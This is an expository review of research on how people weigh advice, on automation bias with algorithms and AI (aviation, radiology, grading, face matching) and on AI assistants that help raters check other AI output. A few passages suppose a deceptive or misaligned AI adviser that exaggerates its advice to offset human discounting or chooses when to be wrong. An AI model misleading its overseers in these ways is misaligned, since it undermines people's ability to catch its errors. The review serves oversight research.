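An average weight of 0.4 on advice could mean that everyone moves 40% of the way toward it, or that 60% of people ignore it and 40% adopt it outright. If judge and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent and average zero, moving 40% of the way cuts the average squared error by 48%, while picking one of the two estimates at random doesn't reduce it.

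Soll and Larrick (2009) observed that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that people in Soll and Larrick's four experiments chose one estimate outright in close to half of cases and averaged in about a fifth. The answers of Yaniv's students were similarly spread out. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of them, 0.7 or more in 22%, and in between in only 20%.

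*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) treats advice-taking as two steps. A person first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Someone who compromises then decides how far to move toward the advice. The paper uses a statistical model called a *hurdle model* to estimate the two steps separately. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* (Helmer, Ventura and colleagues) applies this approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Overall, people compromised most often and adopted advice outright fairly rarely. But responses varied widely across studies and individuals, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

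In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, family doctors revised their estimates after seeing an algorithm's advice, giving the advice an average weight of 0.54. They ignored the algorithm completely in 29% of their responses, so the average weight in the other 71% must have been about 0.76. A balanced average can therefore combine under-reliance and over-reliance, and an overseer might have to deal with both in the same group of people.

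### Advice that is close to the first estimate, or far from it

In a second experiment, Yaniv gave 48 students advice that was on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their first answers. The more accurate half gave advice at these distances weights of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.17. The less accurate half showed no clear pattern, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. Although the more accurate students gave the most distant advice the least weight, it moved their answers by about 16 years (17% of 94), twice as far as the nearest advice did.

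In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight estimates at once, and people largely disregarded the ones furthest from their own. Accuracy can improve when people instead drop the estimates furthest from the consensus, which may include their own first answer.

Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment on the distances between European capitals and found that people discounted advice that was too similar to their own estimate, as well as advice that was too different. They usually declined the similar advice altogether, perhaps because it gave them little reason to change their estimate. The formula is also sensitive to small changes when advice is close, since moving one year towards advice that is two years away counts as a weight of 0.5.

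Yaniv's third experiment suggests that distrusting wildly different answers, though reasonable for people who know a subject, only weakly separates good advice from bad. The computer generated the advice by adding or subtracting a number of years, so that half of it pointed away from the truth. The more accurate students gave an average weight of about 0.31 to advice that pointed towards the truth and 0.23 to advice that pointed away, and the gap was smaller for the less accurate students. Overall, errors fell by only 3%, compared with 20% in the other two experiments, where the advice consisted of real students' estimates. Most of the 20% improvement seems to have come from the quality of the advice rather than the students' skill in judging it.

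### Is discounting a mistake?

Discounting advice is arguably a mistake because independent errors partly cancel out when estimates are averaged. The average of two independent estimates has a variance equal to a quarter of the sum of their variances. Bednarik and Schultze show that averaging therefore beats keeping one's own estimate unless the adviser's error variance is more than three times one's own, so people can benefit from advice that is noticeably worse than their own judgment. The best weight on the advice is 0.5 if the adviser is as accurate as the judge, and 0.75 if the adviser has a third of the judge's error variance.

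Giving advice too little weight, if it is a mistake, adds fairly little error. In the same model, a judge who moves 25% of the way towards an equally accurate adviser removes 37.5% of the error variance, while averaging would remove 50%. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight for the students would have been 0.44, which was 0.17 more than they gave, and that raising their weights by this amount would have reduced their remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The students had already gained most of the benefit by giving the advice some weight.

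In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery objects that the standard view considers too narrow a problem. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the experiments, trusting too easily can harm them. In Jaquiery's computer simulations of evolution, a built-in preference for one's own information could emerge under conditions that are common in real advice-taking, including when advisers aren't genuinely trying to help. The simulations show that discounting advice could have evolved as a defence, but they don't establish that it did.

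Jaquiery also tested whether people discount advice according to the adviser's motives. Participants estimated dates with help from two advisers, after reading that one would give the best advice it could and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". A computer generated both advisers' advice in the same way. The advice was off by about 8 years on average, and the participants' own first estimates by about 19. Even when participants rated a piece of advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the trusted adviser and 0.48 if it came from the suspect one.

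The analysis included only 17 people, although an earlier study with the same design had the same results. Jaquiery also excluded anyone who almost never changed an answer, which pushes the weights up. Still, the result fits the idea of a defence, since people were more guarded with an adviser who might have bad motives. It doesn't show that they can spot deception, because neither adviser was deceiving them and suspicion could only make their answers less accurate. People mainly discounted the suspect adviser's advice when it was far from their own estimate, so they would probably have accepted a misleading answer that was close to what they already believed.

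Jaeger (2012) gives another reason to doubt the defence. In a recognition-memory experiment, people kept treating hints as potentially informative even when the hints were right only 25% of the time. They used the hints mainly when their own memory was weak. People who ask an AI for help with a task they can't judge well are often in the same position.

A fixed discount is a poor defence against deceptive advice. A judge who always moves 30% of the way toward the advice loses some of the benefit when it is honest, and a deceptive adviser who knows the discount can exaggerate to offset it. Discounting advice more heavily the further it is from the judge's own estimate is harder to exploit. This partly resembles Dworczak and Smolin's trust region, which limits only extreme reports, although their limits do not depend on the judge's own evidence about the case.

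### Advice from algorithms

People also discount statistical advice. Yaniv describes an older experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical forecast. The statistical forecasts were better, as Treffenstädt notes, but people kept discounting them even when they learned the outcomes.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* in 2015. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes their main finding that people who see an algorithm make mistakes lose confidence in it and become less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster. This happened even in a task where the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error. Logg and colleagues reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in 2019. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors (2025)* summarises their finding as people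 sometimes being more likely to follow identical advice when it comes from an algorithm than from a person.

The two findings are compatible, because people in Dietvorst's experiments had watched the algorithm fail, whereas appreciation often appears when people know little about how the algorithm works. Researchers also define "aversion" differently: according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the word only when people reject an algorithm that is recognisably the best option, while others use it for any basic disapproval of algorithms.

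Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg's data and found that appreciation came from the first of their two steps. Both lay people and experts were more likely to adopt advice outright when it came from an algorithm, but those who compromised did not move further towards it. If that holds for AI assistants, the label "AI" would mainly lead to more copying, which is the kind of influence an overseer should worry about most. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites the same research by Logg for the claim that experts are often more averse to algorithms. Both can be true if some experts reject algorithms' advice and others copy it.

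The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) tries to reconcile the conflicting results. It covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Otherwise, they tended to prefer humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it.

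Checking a factual claim or a piece of code is impersonal work, and many people now consider AI capable of it, so algorithm appreciation seems more likely than aversion there. Appreciation also seems more likely when the work is difficult, since *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people rely more on algorithms, relative to other people, as a task gets harder.

People can like an adviser without following its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations (2026)*, participants discussed a donation with an AI or a human adviser. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but the final donations of those who had an AI adviser did not differ from those of people who had a human adviser or none. Such comparisons are also getting harder to run, because only 64% of participants with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human.

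### Whether a first estimate changes the final one

Calculating a weight of advice requires a first estimate, so the usual experiment cannot show what people would have done if they hadn't given one. Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, tested this by comparing groups of participants who guessed people's ages from photographs. Some guessed before seeing any advice and could then revise, while others saw the advice first.

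*Some Advice on Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in an experiment with 1,232 participants, those who guessed before seeing advice were more accurate overall than those who saw it first, and that advice in either order was better than none. When the advice was the median of other people's guesses, participants who saw it first ended up further from it. They had less confidence in the advice and were more likely to look for other cues, so they adjusted away from a number that was usually good. When the advice was bad, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60, people who saw it first stayed too close to it.

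In this experiment, then, asking for an unaided judgment first made the assisted one more accurate.

Having an opinion can also make people worse at using advice. *Decision-making for a social world (2011)* describes an experiment in which "blindfolded" participants saw other people's estimates but could not form their own. They were more accurate than participants who could, because those participants stuck to their prior opinions and made too little use of the others' estimates. This is compatible with Rader's result, because everyone in Rader's experiment saw the photograph and could form an opinion, and the groups differed only in when they did so. Raters with no view of their own might combine other opinions very well, but they can't serve as an independent check on an AI.

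Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people asking for numerical advice mentioned their own estimate between 20 and 50% of the time, which makes it harder for the adviser to judge independently. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025), they argue that thinking independently first makes people more likely to mention their estimate. This is another reason to record an unaided verdict where the assistant cannot see it.

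### From numerical estimates to verdicts on AI output

A rater who has to mark a sentence true or false cannot record a partial shift toward the AI's answer. Suppose the rater thinks there is a 30% chance that the sentence is true, and the AI reports 95%. With a weight of 0.27, the rater moves 27% of the way to the AI's estimate, reaches 48%, and still marks the sentence false. With a weight of 0.39, the rater reaches 55% and marks it true. A rater who started at 10% would need a weight of 0.47 to change the verdict. The same weight on advice can therefore change many verdicts among unsure raters and none among confident ones. An overseer who collects only verdicts will miss every shift that stops short of 50%, so it would help to ask for probabilities too.

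The main argument against discounting advice is also weaker for verdicts. Averaging two wrong dates can give nearly the right one, but yes/no verdicts can't be averaged this way. When a rater and an AI disagree on a yes/no question, one of them is right, and the rater has to work out which.

The advice in most of these experiments was also just a number, with no explanation. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, they should discount an AI assistant's advice less when the assistant gives reasons, even bad ones. But reasons may matter less than this suggests. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification (2025)* reports that the chatbot's advice influenced people's moral judgments whether or not it came with an argument.

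Weight of advice also leaves out confidence. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (Soll, Palley and Rader, 2022) distinguishes revising a best guess from revising the probabilities around it, and examines how advice can make overconfidence worse. This omission matters most when the adviser agrees with the judge. The formula then divides by zero, so researchers can't calculate a weight for a rater who was wrong, heard the same wrong answer from an AI and became more certain of it.

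## Experiments in which automated advice is wrong

Researchers who study automation bias usually decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, then count how often people follow the wrong advice. Interpreting that count requires knowing how well people would have done without the machine.

People make two kinds of error with an automated aid. An *error of commission* is following the aid's wrong advice when other available information contradicts it, as when a rater marks a false sentence true because an AI fact-checker labeled it accurate. An *error of omission* is missing something because the aid did not flag it. For example, a lawyer might read only the clauses an AI highlighted and overlook a faulty one elsewhere.

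### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured both errors with a simple flight simulator. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students also had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew the computer could be wrong and the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the computer gave a wrong prompt six times and no prompt another six times.

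Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the average scores of the two groups.

| What the computer did | Events | Right with the computer | Right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the computer also followed 65% of its wrong prompts. The 6.0 in the table was calculated by subtraction and may only reflect that students without a computer had no wrong prompt to follow.

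Over all 100 events, the students with the computer got five more right than the unaided students. Skitka and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this is true only of the 12 events on which the computer failed. The students with the computer gained about 11 events from correct prompts and lost about 6 to missing and wrong ones. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable computer, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five.

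The unaided students had the same workload and caught nearly all of the same events, so the omissions were not ordinary lapses of attention. Because the comparison is between groups, it does not show how many verdicts any student changed.

In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt, and some were told beforehand that they must check every prompt. None of these measures detectably reduced either kind of error. Explaining both kinds of error to students, and how to avoid them, reduced errors of commission from 3.8 out of six with the usual training to 2.6, but had no effect on errors of omission, where there is no prompt to give people a reason to check.

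Professional pilots make errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning display falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. These flights had no unaided comparison, but most of the pilots acted on too little evidence by their own stated standard.

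### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all three experience levels graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8%, and very experienced readers 45.5%.

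*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives 80% as the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their accuracy alone. The 60-point gap between that figure and the 20% with wrong advice therefore combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The trainee radiologists who graded the same mammograms twice, four weeks apart, matched the experts' grade 47% of the time when unaided. If inexperienced readers here would also have graded 47% correctly without help, right suggestions would have added 33 points and wrong ones would have taken away 27. The readers and images were different, so this is only an illustration, but the harm is probably well short of 60 points.

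*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers rate 20 brain scans for suspected aneurysms, once with AI markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. If the three experience groups were of equal size, half of the scans had such a false alarm. Each percentage rests on only 30 readings, so the study gives better evidence that false alarms sway inexperienced readers than that they don't sway very experienced ones.

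*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainees using a commercial AI product whose errors occurred naturally rather than being planted. The trainees changed their grade in 216 of 2,230 readings. Of these changes, 61% moved the grade closer to the experts' and 37% moved it further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose by only one percentage point, which could be chance. However, on the breasts the experts considered suspicious enough to act on, the trainees' agreement rose from 72% to 82%.

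The trainees also gave a reason whenever they changed a grade or their confidence in it. For 37% of the changed grades, they said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and for 32%, that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment. The rest had other or unclear reasons. If these reports are accurate, information and deference contributed about equally to the changed grades. In another 325 readings, the trainees kept their grade but changed how confident they were in it, usually becoming more confident. They cited trust in the AI in 83% of these readings.

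### Judging before or after the advice

An overseer who wants an unaided verdict has to collect it before the person sees the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also protects the person's later verdict from wrong advice. In the experiment, 150 people in Spain rated three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. For each defendant, participants read seven testimonies that all pointed the same way. A fictitious AI gave a rating that fitted the testimonies in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

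Half of the participants judged each defendant first, then saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. In the third case, 66% of them were right before they saw the rating and 43% afterwards, a net loss of 17 right verdicts among 74 people. The other half saw the AI's rating first, and 34% were right when they confirmed or changed it. The difference between 43% and 34% could easily be chance. Judging first gave the researchers a better unaided verdict but did little to protect people from the wrong rating. Nobody judged twice without advice, so some of the 23-point fall may come from reconsidering, but probably not all of it.

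Only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, while another 32 settled on "medium". An overseer who looked only for verdicts that flipped to match the AI would have missed most of its effect. Whether all of that effect was harmful is debatable, because a person who reads seven testimonies of innocence and then sees a previously dependable system report a high probability of guilt could reasonably become less certain.

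In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases. The AI's rating was wrong in three of them, and the testimonies were even clearer than before. When the testimonies pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the wrong rating put guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while those who had seen it put guilt at 28. When the testimonies pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who had not seen the wrong rating and 71 for those who had. Correct ratings made no detectable difference. With the AI's rating on the screen, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right, so judging first again gave no lasting protection. However, Agudo and colleagues used a 100-point scale in the first step and a three-point scale in the second, so nobody can count how many verdicts changed.

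Other experiments have found more benefit from having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in which participants had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had to decide first followed it less often and did better than people who saw its answer immediately, although neither group avoided over-reliance completely. Buçinca and colleagues call this requirement a *cognitive forcing function*, because it is meant to make people think analytically instead of taking a shortcut. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who predicted both before and after seeing an algorithm's score were more accurate than those who saw the score first or not at all.

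Forcing people to decide first can make them reject good advice as well as bad. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right about 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 80 people saw the model's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to request it for the other half. They requested it 27% of the time and were then especially likely to follow it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When the model was wrong, they did better on pairs for which they had not requested its answer, and when it was right, they did worse on those pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

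In another experiment, the model's answer was always visible, but people had to request a score for how similar the two faces were. They requested it for only 13% of pairs, and followed the model less often when they did. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people requested the answer when they were undecided and the similarity score when they already doubted the answer. A request could therefore reflect either deference or suspicion, depending on what people asked to see.

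The last experiment is especially useful for an overseer, because it recorded both verdicts from the same person. In one of its conditions, 86 people each judged 40 pairs alone, and saw the model's answer only when it contradicted theirs. They could then change their verdict. The published percentages imply the following counts for the 3,440 judgments:

- People were right 3,036 times unaided, or 88.3% of the time.
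- They disagreed with the model 530 times. The model was right in 338 of these cases and the person in 192.
- They changed 231 verdicts, of which 200 were helpful changes and 31 were harmful.

Accuracy rose by 4.9 points to 93.2%, slightly above the model's own. People changed about 50% of all their wrong verdicts and 1% of their right ones. The first rate was almost 50 times the second, and accuracy would have risen at any ratio above 7.5. People were also selective about which verdicts they changed, since changing the same number at random among the disagreements would have raised accuracy by only about 1.8 points.

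Showing the model's answer only after a disagreement made people better at resisting the wrong answers they saw, but it did not correct errors that the person and the model shared. In 66 cases both made the same mistake, so the person never got a reason to reconsider. When these cases are included, people ended up with the model's wrong answer in 2.8% of all judgments, compared with 2.1% when they saw every answer immediately. The *hybrid confirmation tree*, which sends disagreements to a second person, also misses shared errors.

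### Whether the label "AI" matters

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tests whether experts correct an AI's mistake as readily as a colleague's. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed one exercise with five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggested grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and should have earned an 8, or one correct answer and should have earned a 2. Teachers were randomly told that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

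Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between each teacher's own grade and the fair grade. Leaving the suggested grade of 5 unchanged would give a gap of three points. When the suggested grade was too harsh, the average gap was 1.4 points under the human label and 1.6 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

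No teacher graded without a suggestion, so the experiment measures the effect of the label but not of the advice. The remaining gap may come from the suggested 5 or from some teachers' own views about what one correct answer out of five deserves. It is also unclear why the label had an effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both situations.

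A second experiment found no overall effect of labelling advice as human or AI. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic. Each face came with a prediction of whether it was real, supposedly made by people or by an AI. The predictions were right half the time, so they carried no information. Participants were right about 67% of the time with the human label and 66% with the AI label, close to the 67% that different people scored unaided in an earlier study.

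This average combines large effects in both directions. Participants classified 76% of faces correctly when the guidance was right and 57% when it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was right. But people who ignored the guidance and were right 67% of the time would also agree with it more often when it was right (67% of cases) than when it was wrong (33%).

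A better test is how many right and wrong answers people abandoned when the guidance contradicted them. Assuming that nobody abandoned an answer the guidance supported, a baseline of 67% implies that people changed about 27% of their wrong answers and 15% of their right ones, which is some sign of good judgment. If the baseline is instead 71%, about the average earlier accuracy for the chosen faces, they changed 16% of their wrong answers and 20% of their right ones, which is no sign of good judgment. A few points' uncertainty about unaided accuracy is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion, and unaided verdicts from the same participants would have removed much of that uncertainty.

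Being comfortable with AI did not protect people from wrong advice in either study. In one, participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when the guidance was labelled as AI. In the other, the harsh AI label clearly affected teachers who considered themselves good with technology and had no clear effect on the other teachers, although the difference between the groups is uncertain.

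### Planted errors and ordinary use

These error rates range from 7.5% in the face-matching experiments to 100% in the grading experiment. A high rate lets researchers observe many responses to wrong advice without testing thousands of people. They can then measure how susceptible people are to wrong advice, but not what share of changed verdicts would be harmful in ordinary use.

The experiment by Kokje and colleagues can illustrate the difference. When the model's verdict differed from theirs, people changed 59% of their wrong verdicts and 16% of their right ones. Suppose that only the model's error rate varied, while these rates and people's unaided accuracy, both on the pairs the model got right and on those it got wrong, stayed the same.

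| Share of the model's answers that are wrong | Share of changed verdicts that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 7.5% (the actual rate) | 13% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 66% |

The same behaviour looks excellent in the second row of the table and terrible in the last. In the mammography experiment with planted errors, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In the experiment with synthetic faces, half of the guidance was wrong. Neither experiment could show how often a changed verdict is harmful when people use a more accurate system.

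The rates would not stay the same, however. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on a more accurate face-matching system even when they weren't told its accuracy. People may therefore be more likely to follow a wrong answer when wrong answers are rare. An experiment with many planted errors could then overestimate the share of changes that are harmful but underestimate how likely people are to follow any given error in practice.

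Planted errors can also differ in kind from a model's real errors. The planted wrong ratings of defendants contradicted nearly everything the participants had read. The face-recognition model's real errors were more common on pairs that people also found hard. Unaided, people were wrong on 26% of the pairs the model got wrong and 11% of the pairs it got right. People have a better chance of noticing an error that contradicts obvious evidence than one they would have made themselves.

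For an overseer concerned about ordinary mistakes by a well-tested assistant, the more useful number is the share of harmful changes at the assistant's actual error rate. An overseer who fears a misaligned adviser instead needs to know how people respond to each wrong answer, because such an adviser could choose when to be wrong.

### When following the aid is reasonable

People who follow wrong advice may still be using the aid sensibly, because checking takes time and attention, and a person who checks may be wrong more often than the aid.

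The face-matching data support this reply. When people and the model disagreed, the model was right 64% of the time, so someone with no other information should always have switched to the model's answer. People kept a wrong verdict 138 times and gave up a right one 31 times. They made more errors through under-reliance than over-reliance, so counting only the 31 harmful changes as failures would be misleading.

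The flight simulator results only partly support the reply. Students with the computer did better overall, so relying on it was better than not having it. But they could have avoided the errors and kept most of the benefit by checking the gauges, which they knew were always right. Being too busy to check doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the unaided students were just as busy and still noticed 97% of the events that the computer failed to announce. If the students with the computer had saved effort by not checking, they might have tracked the moving target better or found the task easier, but Skitka found neither effect. They also underestimated the computer's accuracy. On average, they thought about 18% of its prompts were wrong, when the true figure was about 6%.

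The reply is weakest for the grading experiment, where teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers in front of them. The effort of checking therefore doesn't explain their deference to harsh AI grades. In the synthetic faces experiment, it was reasonable at first to give some weight to guidance of unknown quality, and participants got no feedback showing that it was worthless. Those who said they always used the guidance were right 62% of the time, compared with 70% for those who said they did not use it.

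Even when following the aid is reasonable, it makes a person's verdict less useful for detecting the aid's errors. The students with the computer got more events right than the unaided students, but they resisted only about a third of its wrong prompts. An overseer who wants the most accurate verdicts would choose the aided students, but to find out when the computer fails, it would be better to compare its prompts with the responses of students who never saw them.

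## Experiments with AI assistants for people who rate AI output

A few experiments give an AI assistant to people rating what another AI wrote. OpenAI ran two of the early ones, in which the assistant was a critic that looked for flaws. Google DeepMind later compared several kinds of assistance on one task.

### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. The writers of some summaries had planted a flaw that was hard to spot. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them.

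The writers of the misleading summaries judged flaws on the longer, assisted lists to be valid almost as often as flaws found without help (71% versus 73%). But most of the flaws on the assisted lists came from the model, and people edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

Raters who saw critiques also gave model-written summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 from raters who did not. The ratings have no reference label, so either group could be closer to the truth. The critic criticized even perfect summaries, so reading its complaints would probably lower ratings whether or not people learned anything from them.

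McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. They filled in the review form with its comments, which experienced programmers could delete, edit or add to. The resulting reviews covered more of the serious problems than reviews by programmers alone, but no more than CriticGPT's own. The programmers helped by removing false alarms, so the joint reviews reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone, though still more than unaided programmers did.

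CriticGPT also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers were similarly harsh on only 6% of "flawless" answers. Reading a critique probably explains only part of this gap, because CriticGPT chose which answers were reviewed with critiques, while the 6% probably comes from unselected answers.

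McAleese and colleagues warn that AI critics may remove some human biases from training labels but introduce new, consistent ones. These shared biases do not cancel out across many raters as separate mistakes do.

### Where people beat the AI fact-checker

The DeepMind experiments had reference labels for everything. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Bridgers describes the setup as a sandwich because the AI is better at fact-checking than ordinary raters but worse than the trained people who supplied the labels. Researchers can therefore simulate the supervision of an AI that is better than its supervisors and still score the results.

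The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It checked each sentence 50 times, and software discarded the badly formatted attempts. Its verdict was the most common answer among the remaining attempts, and its confidence was the share of those that gave that answer. The confidence scores matched its accuracy fairly well.

In the first experiment, 475 people rated sentences without the assistant, though they could search the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote of several raters 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

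*Confidence-based routing*, which Jain and colleagues call hybridization, makes use of this by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and using the human verdict otherwise. With the threshold at 62%, accuracy over all the sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The 280 sentences are about 15% of the total, so a lead of 10.8 points on them adds 1.6 points overall.

The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone. A more serious limit for an overseer is that nobody checks the other 1,638 sentences. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, only 111 of them in the 280 sentences that went to people. The AI was more confident about the other 125, more than half the total, so routing leaves them uncorrected.

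### What raters saw, and how well they did

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of assistance alongside a new unaided group. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where someone who copied the AI would do worse than someone who ignored it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
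| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is derived from the other figures, not published. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but roughly 16 points worse than people without help when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score gave a similar result, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and clearly reduced accuracy when it was wrong. Raters relied too much on the display despite its warnings and instructions to be critical of it.

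Average accuracy was still 2.5 points higher with the fuller display than without help, though this difference could be due to chance. As Bridgers had warned, the harm did not show up in the average.

Quotations without a verdict were the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. One explanation is that the AI can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if its quotations were accurate and relevant. Raters who saw only those quotations could still draw the right conclusion. But the AI was wrong on only 111 sentences, so the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of a few points.

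The effect of a verdict on its own is less clear. Showing people a verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence or reasoning, significantly lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong. Showing a verdict alone did not, and neither did showing evidence and reasoning without a verdict. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on the AI when a verdict comes with something else. But for at least one of the displays without a statistically significant effect, the estimated harm was almost as large as for the verdict with a confidence score and narrowly missed the significance threshold, so the experiment is weak evidence that a bare verdict is safer.

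The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same, they would do better overall with the fuller display than with quotations alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than raters with either display. An overseer who cares about nothing but accuracy would therefore choose the fuller display only when the AI is right on about 74% to 76% of the sentences.

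Over-reliance persisted in a further test where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters were 67.1% accurate with this bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain over-reliance. Every form of assistance also made raters slower on average, and search results alone slowed them the most, so raters were not saving time by copying.

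### When raters had more practice

To combine assistance with routing, Jain and colleagues needed more ratings per sentence, so they ran the version with quotations again and let earlier participants return. The majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and routing reached 91.3% accuracy over all the sentences. Routing with unaided raters had reached 89.3%, so the quotations appear to have added two percentage points.

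The unaided ratings came from the first experiment, while the assisted ratings came from people who had practiced since then. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

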